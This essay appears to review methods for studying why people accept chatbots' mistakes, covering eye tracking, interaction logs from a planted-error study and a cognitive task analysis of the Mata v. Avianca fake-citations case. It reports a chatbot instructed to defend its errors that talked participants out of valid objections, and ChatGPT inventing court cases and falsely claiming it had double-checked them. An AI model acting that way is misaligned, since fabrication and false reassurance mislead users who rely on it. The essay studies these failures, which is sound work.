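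Knowing that their eyes were being tracked made no detectable difference to viewers when the videos showed objects such as a bouncing ball. It probably makes little difference with most text either, because people don't usually mind being seen reading about everyday topics such as parking. It might matter more with a question about an embarrassing illness.

Eye tracking seems to have little effect on behavior in most laboratory tasks. *An examination of the effects of eye-tracking on behavior in psychology experiments* tested six questionnaires and five tasks, and found a change only in a gambling task, where people whose eyes were tracked accepted fewer bad bets and took longer to decide on them. *Does Eye-Tracking Have an Effect on Economic Behavior?* randomly assigned people to play eight economic games with or without tracking, and found the same outcomes in seven. In the eighth, a test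 of attitudes to risk, the people who behaved differently were those who had needed several calibration attempts. Repeated calibration may have made them more conscious of the tracker, but people whose eyes are difficult to track may also differ in other ways.

The gambling result is relevant because accepting a chatbot's answer can also be a gamble. If tracking makes people slower and more cautious about bad bets, it might do the same when they decide whether to trust a doubtful claim. They may also open a source because checking looks responsible. None of these experiments had people read a chatbot's answer, so these effects are only possibilities.

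Readers often feel that eye tracking affects them. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, a study of people reading in a second language, 13 of the 17 who were tracked said that it had affected them negatively, though 12 of the 13 described the effect as limited. Their complaints included having to keep their head still and knowing that the machine was following their eyes. People can be wrong about what influenced them, but keeping their head still is clearly different from how they read at home.

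Researchers can avoid the problem by tracking people without telling them. In *Covert eye-tracking*, most participants did not suspect that anyone had recorded their eyes. But researchers then have less control over how people sit and where they look, and may lose data. Covert tracking also means deceiving people. Wong and Stephen told their participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their recordings, but none did.

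A less drastic option is to let people get used to the tracker during an unrelated task, and to avoid recalibrating it shortly before they reach the planted error. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues corrected the recorded gaze afterwards, using a cross that participants had looked at before each answer, which is less noticeable to participants than recalibrating. As with confidence ratings, leaving out eye tracking for a random half of the participants would show whether it changed what people believed.

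## Interaction logs from 77 people given planted errors

Software can record clicks, scrolling and typing without a camera or a calibration screen, so people may forget they are being recorded more easily than with an eye tracker. But researchers have to infer from those actions what people read and thought. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Chang Liu, Qinyi Zhou and colleagues looked for actions that go with accepting a model's mistakes. They recruited 77 people from two universities, who worked on their own computers for about an hour and a half with a chatbot based on GPT-4. A browser extension recorded what they did on the task page and in the chat.

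### Three tasks and a stubborn chatbot

| Task | Planted errors | Could people check elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival | A wrong ranking | No |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Only in the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Yes, by searching the web |

Participants did the ranking twice, once with the chatbot and once alone. They imagined themselves on the moon in one attempt and in a desert in the other, and had 15 minutes for each task.

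The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them. Experts rank a box of matches as the least useful item on the moon, because nothing burns without air. The chatbot ranked matches third, oxygen eighth and water thirteenth, and would give a plausible reason if asked.

For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score is the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. Someone who kept 6 of the 11 errors in the summary scored 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. The score treats leaving an error out the same as correcting it, so a participant who believed everything the chatbot wrote could still get a low score by writing a very short summary.

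The ranking needed a different formula because it has no separate errors to count. The researchers measured how many places, on average, each participant's ranking differed from the experts', and subtracted the result without the chatbot from the result with it. If *D* is this difference, then

overreliance = (*D* − lowest *D*) ÷ (highest *D* − lowest *D*)

where the lowest and highest are those of any participant. Someone who copied the chatbot's ranking exactly would be about six places out on average. Suppose two people do this, but one was two places out when working alone and the other was five. Their values of *D* are 4 and 1. If *D* ranged from −1 to 4 across all participants, the first person would score 1.0 and the second 0.4, although both copied everything. Somebody whose accuracy did not change at all would score 0.2. The formula measures how much worse people did with the chatbot,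 which depends partly on how good they were without it.

It also depends on the moon and desert rankings being equally difficult. In a pilot, people did worse on the desert ranking, so Liu and colleagues left three items out of each score. The items left out of the desert score included the mirror and the overcoat, which the experts ranked first and second.

In the main study, people's rankings were significantly worse with the chatbot than without it in both settings, so the planted errors had an effect.

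### From clicks to clusters

After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 from the ranking, 70 from the summary and 60 from the trip. They analysed them in five steps:

1. They cut each log into windows lasting between 10 and 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
2. They turned each action into a vector, or list, of 37 numbers. Fifteen of these identify the kind of action, one gives the time, two give the page, and 19 record details such as the length of pasted text.
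3. They used an autoencoder to compress each window into 64 numbers.
4. They grouped windows with similar numbers into clusters, and found 154.
5. They kept the 54 clusters whose overreliance scores were similar in two parts of the data, one used to find the clusters and the other to test them.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild the original from the compressed version. To do this well with only 64 numbers, it has to preserve the main features of each window, so windows with similar scrolling and pasting should get similar numbers. The researchers did not give the network the participants' overreliance scores, so it could not learn to sort people by score.

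Of the 54 clusters, 18 had significantly high or low overreliance scores. The researchers examined the 20 windows closest to the centre of each cluster to infer what people were doing. They also read participants' descriptions of how they had reached their answers.

The table shows four of the five patterns the paper reports. Where the paper gives two different counts of the people involved, the table includes both.

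| Pattern | With high overreliance | With low overreliance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph | One to three times a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards | 32 or 36 |
| Reading the task first (summary and trip) | Not found | Scrolling and pausing on the task page, usually in the first half-minute | 22 for the summary; 11 or 13 for the trip |
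| Returning to the reply (ranking) | Three or four switches between pages in ten seconds | Reading the reply, then ranking several items without going back | 7 high, 17 low |
| Moving around the page (summary) | Rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Clicking, typing and deleting in particular places | 34 or 36 |

A link between pasting and overreliance is to be expected, because the errors were in the chatbot's text and anyone who pasted a paragraph without editing it also pasted any errors it contained. The study had no comparison group whose chatbot made no mistakes. People in such a group might have pasted just as often without harm, so the study's results can't be used to distinguish signs of accepting wrong answers from signs of using a chatbot a lot.

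Reading the task first is more informative, because scrolling through the instructions does not itself add or remove errors. One participant with low overreliance described having "an idea in mind of what I wanted to say" before editing the chatbot's version. An initial idea may have given people something to compare the reply with. Or people who read instructions carefully may be more careful in general.

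### Nine people who doubted the chatbot

The fifth pattern appeared among nine people with high overreliance in the ranking task. They did nothing for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation.

A pause alone would be poor evidence of that, because the extension counted any three seconds without an action as idle time. But the log also contained the messages people typed, including "But there is no air on the moon?" and a question about why salt tablets were useful. Both are good objections. Matches are useless on the moon because there is no air, and the experts ranked salt tablets last in the desert, while the chatbot ranked them eighth.

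These participants had high overreliance scores despite their doubts. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." Three others with high scores also described asking the chatbot questions or discussing disagreements with it.

The order of events is more useful than a count of follow-up questions, which would make these people look careful. It shows that they noticed a possible problem, tried to resolve it and then accepted the error. Blanchard and colleagues divide verification into attempting to check an answer and succeeding in finding the error. These participants attempted a check, but they did it by asking the chatbot that had made the mistake.

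These nine people already suspected that chatbots make mistakes, so a warning saying so would have added little. They needed either another source or enough confidence in their own knowledge to overrule the chatbot. The people who pasted the answer unread first needed a reason to doubt it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that participants sensed a mistake but failed to look for outside sources. This criticism is unfair to the participants, because the ranking task did not allow outside sources. The chatbot had also been instructed to defend its answer, so it would not have admitted the error however good the objection was.

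Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues could also question their chatbot, but it was free to search the web and change its answer. They were more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than usual. The effect was small and the tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that follow-up questions work better when the chatbot can change its answer. A direct test would give everyone the same wrong ranking, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that defends it or one that admits the mistake when challenged. If most people who objected corrected their ranking with the second chatbot, the main problem would be the chatbot's defence rather than people's failure to notice the mistake.

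### Problems with the clusters

The evidence for the five patterns is weaker than the number of processing steps might suggest, partly because every window is given the overreliance score of the whole task. If a participant spent ten minutes comparing the chatbot's summary with the article, then ran out of time and pasted the chatbot's version, all her careful reading would be labelled as the behaviour of someone with high overreliance. The clusters can therefore show which actions are common among people who end up with errors, but not when those people accepted an error.

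The windows also overlap heavily. A 15-minute task contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. Sixty people produce about 50,000 of these windows but only 60 overreliance scores. A statistical test that treats the windows as independent will produce far too many false positives. Even the 20 windows at the centre of a cluster could all come from one person, since 20 successive ten-second windows cover only 29 seconds.

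The check against test data may have a similar weakness. Suppose a participant scrolls in an unusual way and has a score of 0.8. If some of her windows are in the data used to find the clusters and others are in the test data, they will probably fall into the same cluster. Their scores will match because they are all 0.8, so the cluster would pass the check even if it reflected only her habits. Liu and colleagues tested their autoencoders on people whose data they had left out, but they do not say whether they also kept each person's windows together when testing the clusters. Their data are public, so other researchers could repeat the check with each person's windows kept together.

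To pass, a cluster also had to show no significant difference between its original and test scores. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the scores are alike, and a cluster with very few windows would pass most easily because the test would be too weak to detect a difference. The second requirement was better. It required the two averages to differ by less than 0.15, which is between one and two of the 11 errors in the summary task. But this second requirement would not help if the same people were in both parts of the data.

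Finally, the researchers inferred how people were thinking, associating frequent pasting with quick, automatic thinking and careful editing with slower, deliberate thinking. They acknowledge that someone may also paste quickly because they know they have only 15 minutes. The supporting evidence comes from short explanations that participants wrote afterwards, and people can be wrong about how they reached an answer. The researchers also sorted these explanations into categories based on the patterns they had already found, so the explanations are not an independent check.

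Liu and colleagues say they do not have enough data to predict overreliance. They still suggest ways for software to respond to the patterns, such as limiting how fast a person can scroll. That seems premature, since someone who had already read the article carefully might also scroll through it quickly.

### When the model makes its own mistakes

Logs are easier to interpret when researchers know exactly when each wrong answer reached the user. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people choose the car in each pair with more cargo space for its length, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The experiment took place in early 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still useful.

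The last comparison relied on the model's own error instead of a planted one. The researchers chose a car, the Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to wrongly give the cargo space with the rear seats up. Only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

The logged queries of 51 people explain the low score. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong car, and the 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked about either car again. Among people who made only one query, most of those who chose wrongly had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who chose correctly tended to put it in their own words. People therefore went wrong both because the model was sensitive to the wording of the question and because they did not check its reply.

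In a second experiment, some people saw the model's low-confidence figures highlighted in red. Accuracy on the difficult comparison was 53% and 58% in the two versions with highlighting, and 26% without it. Among people who began with one complex question, 15 of the 31 with highlighting followed it up, compared with at most 2 of the 19 without it. The highlighting seems to have helped by making people ask again.

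Asking again worked in Spatharioti and colleagues' study because they had supplied the tool with the right figures for every query except the first. Liu and colleagues instead told their chatbot never to back down. Real models can do either. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* defends this choice by citing evidence that models often persist with mistakes, but it also cites research on models that wrongly abandon correct answers when challenged. A planted error can look natural in the first reply and still produce unrealistic results if the model then responds to follow-up questions in an unusual way.

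Natural errors have a different disadvantage, because the questions a model gets wrong may also be unusually hard for people. Comparing them with questions it gets right can therefore be misleading. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) avoided this by generating a true and a false answer to each of 84 questions and showing each participant only one response per question. Adding correct versions to the three tasks would show whether frequent pasting is a sign of overreliance or just of wanting to finish.

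Researchers can also test a log measure by changing something that ought to affect it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much work programmers handed to AI tools. Their software uses keystrokes and screenshots to list the steps a person took and estimate how many an average person would have needed without the tool. If someone took six steps and the estimate was ten, the score is (10 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

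Forty developers built web applications, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. People usually rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The measure being tested averaged 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the other, while the share of AI-written code that people kept did not differ significantly.

People can save work without accepting mistakes. Those with higher scores generally understood their programs less well, but Padmakumar and colleagues also found a group who relied on the tools a lot and understood their programs well. This group had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

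### Instructions that encouraged people to rely on the chatbot

Liu and colleagues considered other ways of recording what participants were thinking. In pilot sessions, people thinking aloud tended to stop talking when unsupervised, and supervision increased their mental workload. People asked to label their behaviour after a task often repeated what they had done without giving reasons. Logging avoided both problems because it did not interrupt anyone.

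The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and take the experiment seriously, and warned that anyone who didn't might be paid less. They made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in 15 minutes. People who would have preferred to write the summary alone had good reasons not to, so the study is weak evidence of how often people rely on chatbots when they have a free choice. The threat to pay may have made people work more carefully, or made them worry that ignoring the chatbot would look like breaking the rules, but the study can't show which effect was stronger.

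The questionnaire may also have affected people. It asked whether they agreed that the system was deceptive, sneaky or harmful. According to the main description of the procedure, participants filled it in after all the tasks, but the appendix presents it as one to fill in after each task. If people saw it before they had finished, it could easily have made them suspicious of the next set of replies.

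Recording can also change who takes part. Most people abandoned the survey by Yazan and colleagues after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the requirement to install the browser extension. People who refuse to install tracking software may also be warier of chatbots, so the experiment could overestimate how much people trust chatbots.

### Who checks, and does it help?

A log of visited pages can show more directly whether people tried to verify an answer. Of the 199 people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 never visited one.

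People describe their habits very differently in surveys. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents reported checking chatbot answers some of the time, about 1% reported always checking and 4% never checking. In the logs, 41% of people checked every answer and 32% checked none. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a person who checks once a week could easily check none of six answers in a row. The large share who checked every answer is harder to explain. The experiment displayed a web search button beside every question and paid a small bonus for right answers, which probably encouraged more checking than people do at home.

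These figures support the idea that checking depends more on the person than on the answer, at least for this kind of question. That may not be true of other kinds of work, because at least one participant in Liu and colleagues' study is quoted as relying heavily on the chatbot for the ranking but carefully rewriting its summary. It is less clear whether people's existing trust in chatbots affects how much they check, because Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions. People who checked the answers and found several mistakes might well have reported low trust as a result.

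Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make people measurably more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used a common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but several sources wrongly credit Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006. If the chatbot answered elephants, a user who checked a website could find the same mistake.

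The log cannot show how often this happened, because it would look the same whether a person found the elephant claim repeated on a second site or opened a correct page but missed the relevant line.

People who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend such tools for checking. But people were no more accurate on questions where they used them more than usual. Better researchers may have been more likely to use several tools.

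The experiment also tested whether a friendly tone makes people more likely to accept a mistake. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high with the friendly chatbot. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the friendly one about two-thirds of the time.

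The estimated effect was almost as large for right answers (*p* = 0.057) as for wrong ones (*p* = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but a simpler explanation is that warmth makes people slightly more agreeable whatever the chatbot says. Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they had decided what to believe, so asking them about their decisions would not have revealed the effect.

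A chatbot's owner, as well as its tone, may affect whether people check its answers. The review by Blanchard and colleagues focuses on AI advisers provided by organisations, such as a company's customer service chatbot or an employer's tool for staff questions. People use these to get something done, and can reasonably assume that the answers come from the organisation itself. Daniel found out about the market on Mill Street by opening the council's page. If a chatbot on that page had given him the wrong answer, he would have had less reason to check further.

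The review found that general warnings about mistakes had weak and inconsistent effects. Specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. But studies of organisations' advisers in real use are rare, and none of the experiments in the review compared different kinds of content. So we don't yet know whether people would check a council chatbot's answer about being towed more carefully than its answer about library opening hours.

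## Reconstructing a mistaken decision afterwards with cognitive task analysis

People rarely make their most serious mistakes with a chatbot while a researcher is watching, and a false belief may last for weeks, much longer than a laboratory session. Cognitive task analysis can begin after the mistake is discovered. In its critical decision method, a researcher takes the person back through one decision in four passes to find out what they knew and believed at each stage.

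Researchers mostly use these methods to learn from people who are good at their work. Militello (2026), for example, describes how the methods informed training for recognising sepsis. An interviewer can ask someone who made a mistake the same questions, but that person may have been a beginner at the part that went wrong.

### Four passes through one decision

For the first pass, Brown and colleagues require an incident in which the person's own decision directly affected the outcome. The interviewer lets the person tell the story, interrupting only to return them to the incident, and then asks whether anything relevant happened before or after it. Daniel might start with the chatbot's reply about Mill Street, and mention only when asked this that he once parked there on a Sunday without trouble.

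Before telling the story back, the interviewer warns that the notes probably contain mistakes, which makes it easier for the person to correct them. The emergency responders in the 51-hour study identified turning points for the timeline by imagining a Hollywood film of the incident and naming its key scenes.

The table shows how the third pass might go with Daniel.

| What the interviewer wants to find | Question | What Daniel's answer might reveal |
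|---|---|---|
| Cues | What were you looking at when you decided? | He saw "no charge" and stopped reading |
| Goals | What mattered most to you at that point? | He wanted to avoid paying, so he thought only about charges |
| Expectations | What did you think the street would be like? | He pictured an ordinary quiet Sunday |
| Alternatives | Did you consider doing anything else? | He thought of ringing his sister, but he was late |

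Some published questions suit chatbots particularly well. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a shorter version of the method with questions about when people turned to guidance and how they knew they could trust it. Brown and colleagues list a question about times when a person's own judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated, based on the idea that experts know equipment can mislead them, while novices may simply trust it.

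The "what if" questions in the fourth pass include what the person would do differently with hindsight and what advice they would give someone else. By then, the person has described what they thought at the time, so they are less likely to confuse it with what they think now.

An ordinary interview might ask Daniel how he uses chatbots and whether he checks their answers. He would probably describe what he thinks his habits are. In the critical decision method, the interviewer keeps him to one Sunday and goes over it with him several times, so if he says he always checks the signs, that has to fit what he did that morning. The interviewer also learns about the person's field beforehand. To interview a lawyer about a case that a chatbot invented, they would need to know how lawyers look cases up.

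### A lawyer and six invented cases

The court record of *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court, contains enough evidence to illustrate these steps, though it is not a study. The judge asked questions for a different purpose than a researcher would, and the lawyers answered them under threat of sanctions.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year limit set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which invented court decisions that supported his argument. His colleague Peter LoDuca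 filed the argument on 1 March 2023. In June, the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

Schwartz is the person to interview, because he did the research and wrote the filing. LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, but he read it only for style and looked up none of the cases. LoDuca's mistake was to trust a colleague he had known for more than 25 years, and studying it would require a separate interview.

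The dates of the filings provide most of the timeline. Schwartz described his beliefs in a sworn declaration on 6 June and at a hearing on 8 June. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces much of the declaration. The table compares what he said he believed at five decision points with the evidence he had.

| Decision point | What Schwartz said he believed | Evidence he had |
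|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March: he uses ChatGPT for legal research | It was "like a super search engine" | He had never used it for work, and knew of it from his family and the press |
| By 1 March: he cites cases he has seen only in part | ChatGPT was picking out the passages relevant to his search | He had asked for the full cases and received excerpts; he knew of free websites for looking up citations |
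| After 15 March: he leaves the filing as it is | ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere, and they might be unpublished or hard to access | Avianca's lawyers had named seven cases they could not find |
| 25 April: he sends the court ChatGPT's excerpts | ChatGPT could not have made up entire cases | The judge had demanded copies, and Schwartz thought the court had searched without success; he had failed to find two of the cases himself |
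| After 4 May: he asks ChatGPT whether a case is real | He already strongly suspected that it was not | The judge had written that six of the cases appeared to be bogus |

The judge did not believe all of this, particularly the claim about 25 April.

Schwartz gave the court his chat history, so we don't have to rely on his memory of what he asked. He first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on where the lawsuit was filed, then stated, without citing any cases, that bankruptcy did pause the time limit. Schwartz then made requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases".

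He says he searched as he would have searched any legal database. That would have been fairly safe in a real database, which returns nothing when no case fits the request, but ChatGPT could invent a case to fit whatever he asked for. His questions were clear, but he was wrong about what he would get back.

The excerpts also contained signs that they were fake. Schwartz said they had convinced him partly because they named judges from the right places, but one of the three judges listed for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented case that led his argument, sat on a different appeals court. The decision first describes the case as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then as a complaint by Anish Varghese about missing a flight. Another invented case cited itself as a precedent. Castel describes the legal analysis in *Varghese* as "gibberish". Someone looking only for a useful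 quotation could have missed all of this.

### Why the warnings might not have worked

Schwartz said he had never considered that ChatGPT might have invented the case. If he thought it was a search engine, a missing case would have suggested a problem with access, because a search engine can find a case that is hard to obtain but not one that nobody wrote.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a case is fake, so the odds are 1 to 99. A search on a free website always fails for a fake case, and fails for 10% of real ones. After a failed search,

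new odds = old odds × (chance of failing if fake ÷ chance of failing if real)

This gives odds of (1 ÷ 99) × (1 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.10, which is a 9% chance that the case is fake. Opposing lawyers then search a professional database, where only 2% of such real cases would be missing, and find nothing. That multiplies the odds by 50, to about 5, or an 83% chance that the case is fake. But if the lawyer had started with odds of zero, they would have stayed at zero after any number of failed searches.

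Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", which amounts to saying that he initially saw no chance that the cases were invented. Castel did not accept that he could have kept thinking so until May. By 25 April, Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court could not find the cases, and failed to find two of them himself. One of his explanations was also weak, because *Varghese* was cited to the Federal Reporter, which publishes appeal decisions. Castel concluded that Schwartz knew it was highly probable that the cases did not exist, and avoided confirming it.

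If Castel is right, Schwartz was misled in March but not in April. His filing on 25 April repeated the false claims, so anyone who scored only the filings would count the same error twice. A clearer warning about chatbots might have prevented the first filing, but it would have done little to prevent the second if Schwartz already suspected the claims were false and did not want to confirm it.

### Two events without dates

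The method's second pass, in which the person corrects the timeline, would have been especially useful here because two important events have no firm date.

The first is an exchange about whether the cases were real. The AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reproduces its wording. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for any confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT answered that they were real too. The programmer Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything.

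Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In an affidavit dated 25 May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which strongly suggests that he had asked before at least one of the filings. In his declaration dated 6 June, he wrote that he asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, and that the answers confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

In the first account, ChatGPT's false reassurance helped mislead him, much as the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment talked people out of sound objections. In the second, the reassurance came too late to affect either filing. The screenshots have no dates, so we cannot tell which account is right and should not use this exchange as an example of a chatbot talking a lawyer out of his doubts.

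The other event is Schwartz's search for the full text of *Varghese*. He testified that he could not find it, but his answer could refer to the period before 1 March or to the weeks before 25 April. If he searched before 1 March, he misread the failed search and cited the case anyway. If he searched only later, he had cited the case without checking it because he saw no need to.

### Testimony under threat of sanctions

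The law gave Schwartz a reason to say he had sincerely believed the cases were real. Castel had raised the question of sanctions without a request from Avianca, so he could impose them only if he found that a lawyer had acted in bad faith, and carelessness was not enough. Fortune (2023) reports that a lawyer for the firm told the judge the filing came from carelessness, and that Schwartz "thought he was dealing with a standard search engine". That may well be true, although it was also his best defence against sanctions.

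Admissions that damaged his defence are more believable. The judge asked whether he had decided to look for the full *Varghese* decision, and he replied, "I did." The question suggested the answer, which would normally make the reply weak evidence of his thinking, but saying yes hurt him because it led directly to his admission that he had not found the case.

Schwartz also corrected his earlier account when he was asked about specific actions. In May, he had sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing, the judge asked what research ChatGPT was supplementing, and Schwartz agreed that ChatGPT had been his research. An interviewer using the critical decision method could ask the same question in the third pass, in a friendlier tone.

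A researcher can promise confidentiality and cannot punish anyone, which removes some of the pressure, but people may still be embarrassed. Schwartz testified that he thought "F.3d", the abbreviation for the third series of the Federal Reporter, meant "federal district, third department". Castel found this impossible to believe from a lawyer with his experience, and Schwartz later gave the correct meaning. A researcher who avoids judging the person might have accepted the first answer and concluded that Schwartz did not know how to look up a federal case.

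Outsiders can sometimes test part of an account. On 27 May, Willison tried to make ChatGPT write out the invented *Varghese* decision and found it surprisingly hard without getting obvious warnings. He wondered whether the lawyers had made an innocent mistake and then covered it up, though he acknowledged that the model might have changed since the winter. But the chat history filed later contains a request for the court's opinion in *Varghese*, which ChatGPT answered with "Certainly!" Rerunning someone's prompts is a sensible check, but it requires the same version of the model and several attempts, since the replies vary.

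### Hindsight and memory

People who know how something turned out tend to think the signs were clearer than they were. In his declaration, Schwartz wrote that "in hindsight" he should have been more sceptical when ChatGPT did not provide the full cases. He presents this as a later judgement. His claim that by May he "highly suspected" *Varghese* was fake is harder to interpret, because he wrote it in June, when he knew for certain that it was.

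In the school busing experiment, students whose opinions had changed remembered always having held the new one. Someone who has since learned that ChatGPT invents cases might similarly remember doubting it earlier than they did. But Schwartz had a legal reason to say his doubts began after the filings. His memory and his defence could have distorted his account in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which had more effect.

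Hindsight affects analysts as well. The warnings look overwhelming in consecutive rows of a table, but 41 days passed between Avianca's brief and the affidavit of 25 April, and Schwartz took a holiday during that time. An analyst can limit this problem by recording only the evidence that the person had at each point. The entry for 25 April would then omit the appeals court clerk's confirmation that no *Varghese* case existed, because nothing suggests that Schwartz knew of it on that date.

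Brown and colleagues accept that people may forget things or invent a stronger reason for a decision afterwards. They argue that retelling the story and inviting corrections helps people remember accurately. They also say that cognitive task analysis is meant to establish how the person dealt with what happened, not exactly what happened.

This second argument works for training, because a trainee can benefit from a good strategy even if the expert did not use it at the time. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies in which training based on cognitive task analysis had an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this training would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. The interviews evidently produce useful knowledge, but a useful account may still be wrong about what happened and in what order, and we need to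 know both to find where a belief went wrong.

### Reliability and omissions

The critical decision method is reliable if a person would tell much the same story in a second interview and two analysts would find much the same turning points. Schwartz gave two accounts of the exchange about *Varghese* only 12 days apart, and they differed on the most important point. We can't use this difference to measure the method's reliability, because he was defending himself and had hired a lawyer between the two accounts.

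Analysts may also divide the same record differently. Schwartz did not tell LoDuca what Avianca's brief said, and some analysts would count that as a sixth decision point. Two people could mark the decision points separately and calculate how far they agreed, as Prather and colleagues did with their recordings of students. Disagreements would often show where the record is too thin to support a conclusion.

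Experts also leave out steps when they describe their work, often because they no longer notice doing them. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) states that experts omit up to 40–70% of key steps or cues when teaching novices without this kind of interview, but the citation for that figure is blank, so it deserves little weight.

Hoffman gives an example of knowledge that interviews can recover. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see on the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would include such a rule, but she could describe it because she used it deliberately.

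A false assumption is harder to recover, because the person may never have thought about it. If someone had asked Schwartz in February to list the steps of his research, he would probably not have included "assume that every case ChatGPT names is real". Asking what he expected, for example "What would ChatGPT do if there were no such case?", would have been more likely to reveal the assumption.

### Interviews with people who use AI

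*Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) comes close to a cognitive task analysis of people using language models. It uses records of people prompting generative AI to model how they decide what to ask, and identifies three difficulties: deciding what the task should be, knowing how to give the instructions, and knowing what to expect in the output. Schwartz knew what he wanted and asked for it plainly, so he seems to have had only the third difficulty, which the paper calls the capability gap.

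Johnson describes a study by Fitzgerald and Morris (2024) of people monitoring satellites, which used interviews designed for people working with machines. Some operators had relied too much on an autonomous scheduler until they learned its limitations. This is closer to being misled, but users of a scheduler do not have to judge whether a fluent paragraph is true. Neither study examined people whom a language model had misled.

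### Rare mistakes and slow ones

Laboratory studies are unlikely to capture a mistake like Schwartz's. Suppose that one task in 1,000 leads to an error this serious. In a study the size of Liu and colleagues', 77 people doing three tasks each would complete 231 tasks. The chance of seeing at least one such error would be

1 − 0.999²³¹ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. An interviewer does not have to wait for the error, because the study begins with someone who has already made it.

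The critical decision method can also be used to trace a belief over a long period. Schwartz first admitted that ChatGPT had produced the cases on 25 May, 12 weeks after the first filing. By then, a failed search, an opponent's brief and two court orders had given him reason to doubt that the cases were real. A think-aloud session could have recorded his first reaction to the excerpts, but it would have ended before Avianca or the court gave any warning.

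Interviews cannot show how common such mistakes are, because they start from incidents where something went wrong. They also depend on somebody having discovered the mistake. This one came to light because Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases. People who still believe a chatbot's false claim cannot report it as a mistake, so researchers who rely on volunteers will miss them. Researchers could find some of these people by checking a random sample of finished work, such as court filings, and interviewing the people whose work cites invented sources.

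Locating the decision points can also show which remedies would have helped. After the incident, Schwartz's firm expanded its research subscription and arranged training on AI. Better access to federal cases might have kept him from turning to ChatGPT, and training might have corrected his belief that it was a search engine. Neither remedy addresses what happened after 15 March, when LoDuca forwarded Avianca's brief unread and Schwartz read it but did not act on it. If the firm had required a lawyer who did not write the filing to look up every disputed case, that lawyer would have discovered the invented ones within days, whatever Schwartz believed about ChatGPT.
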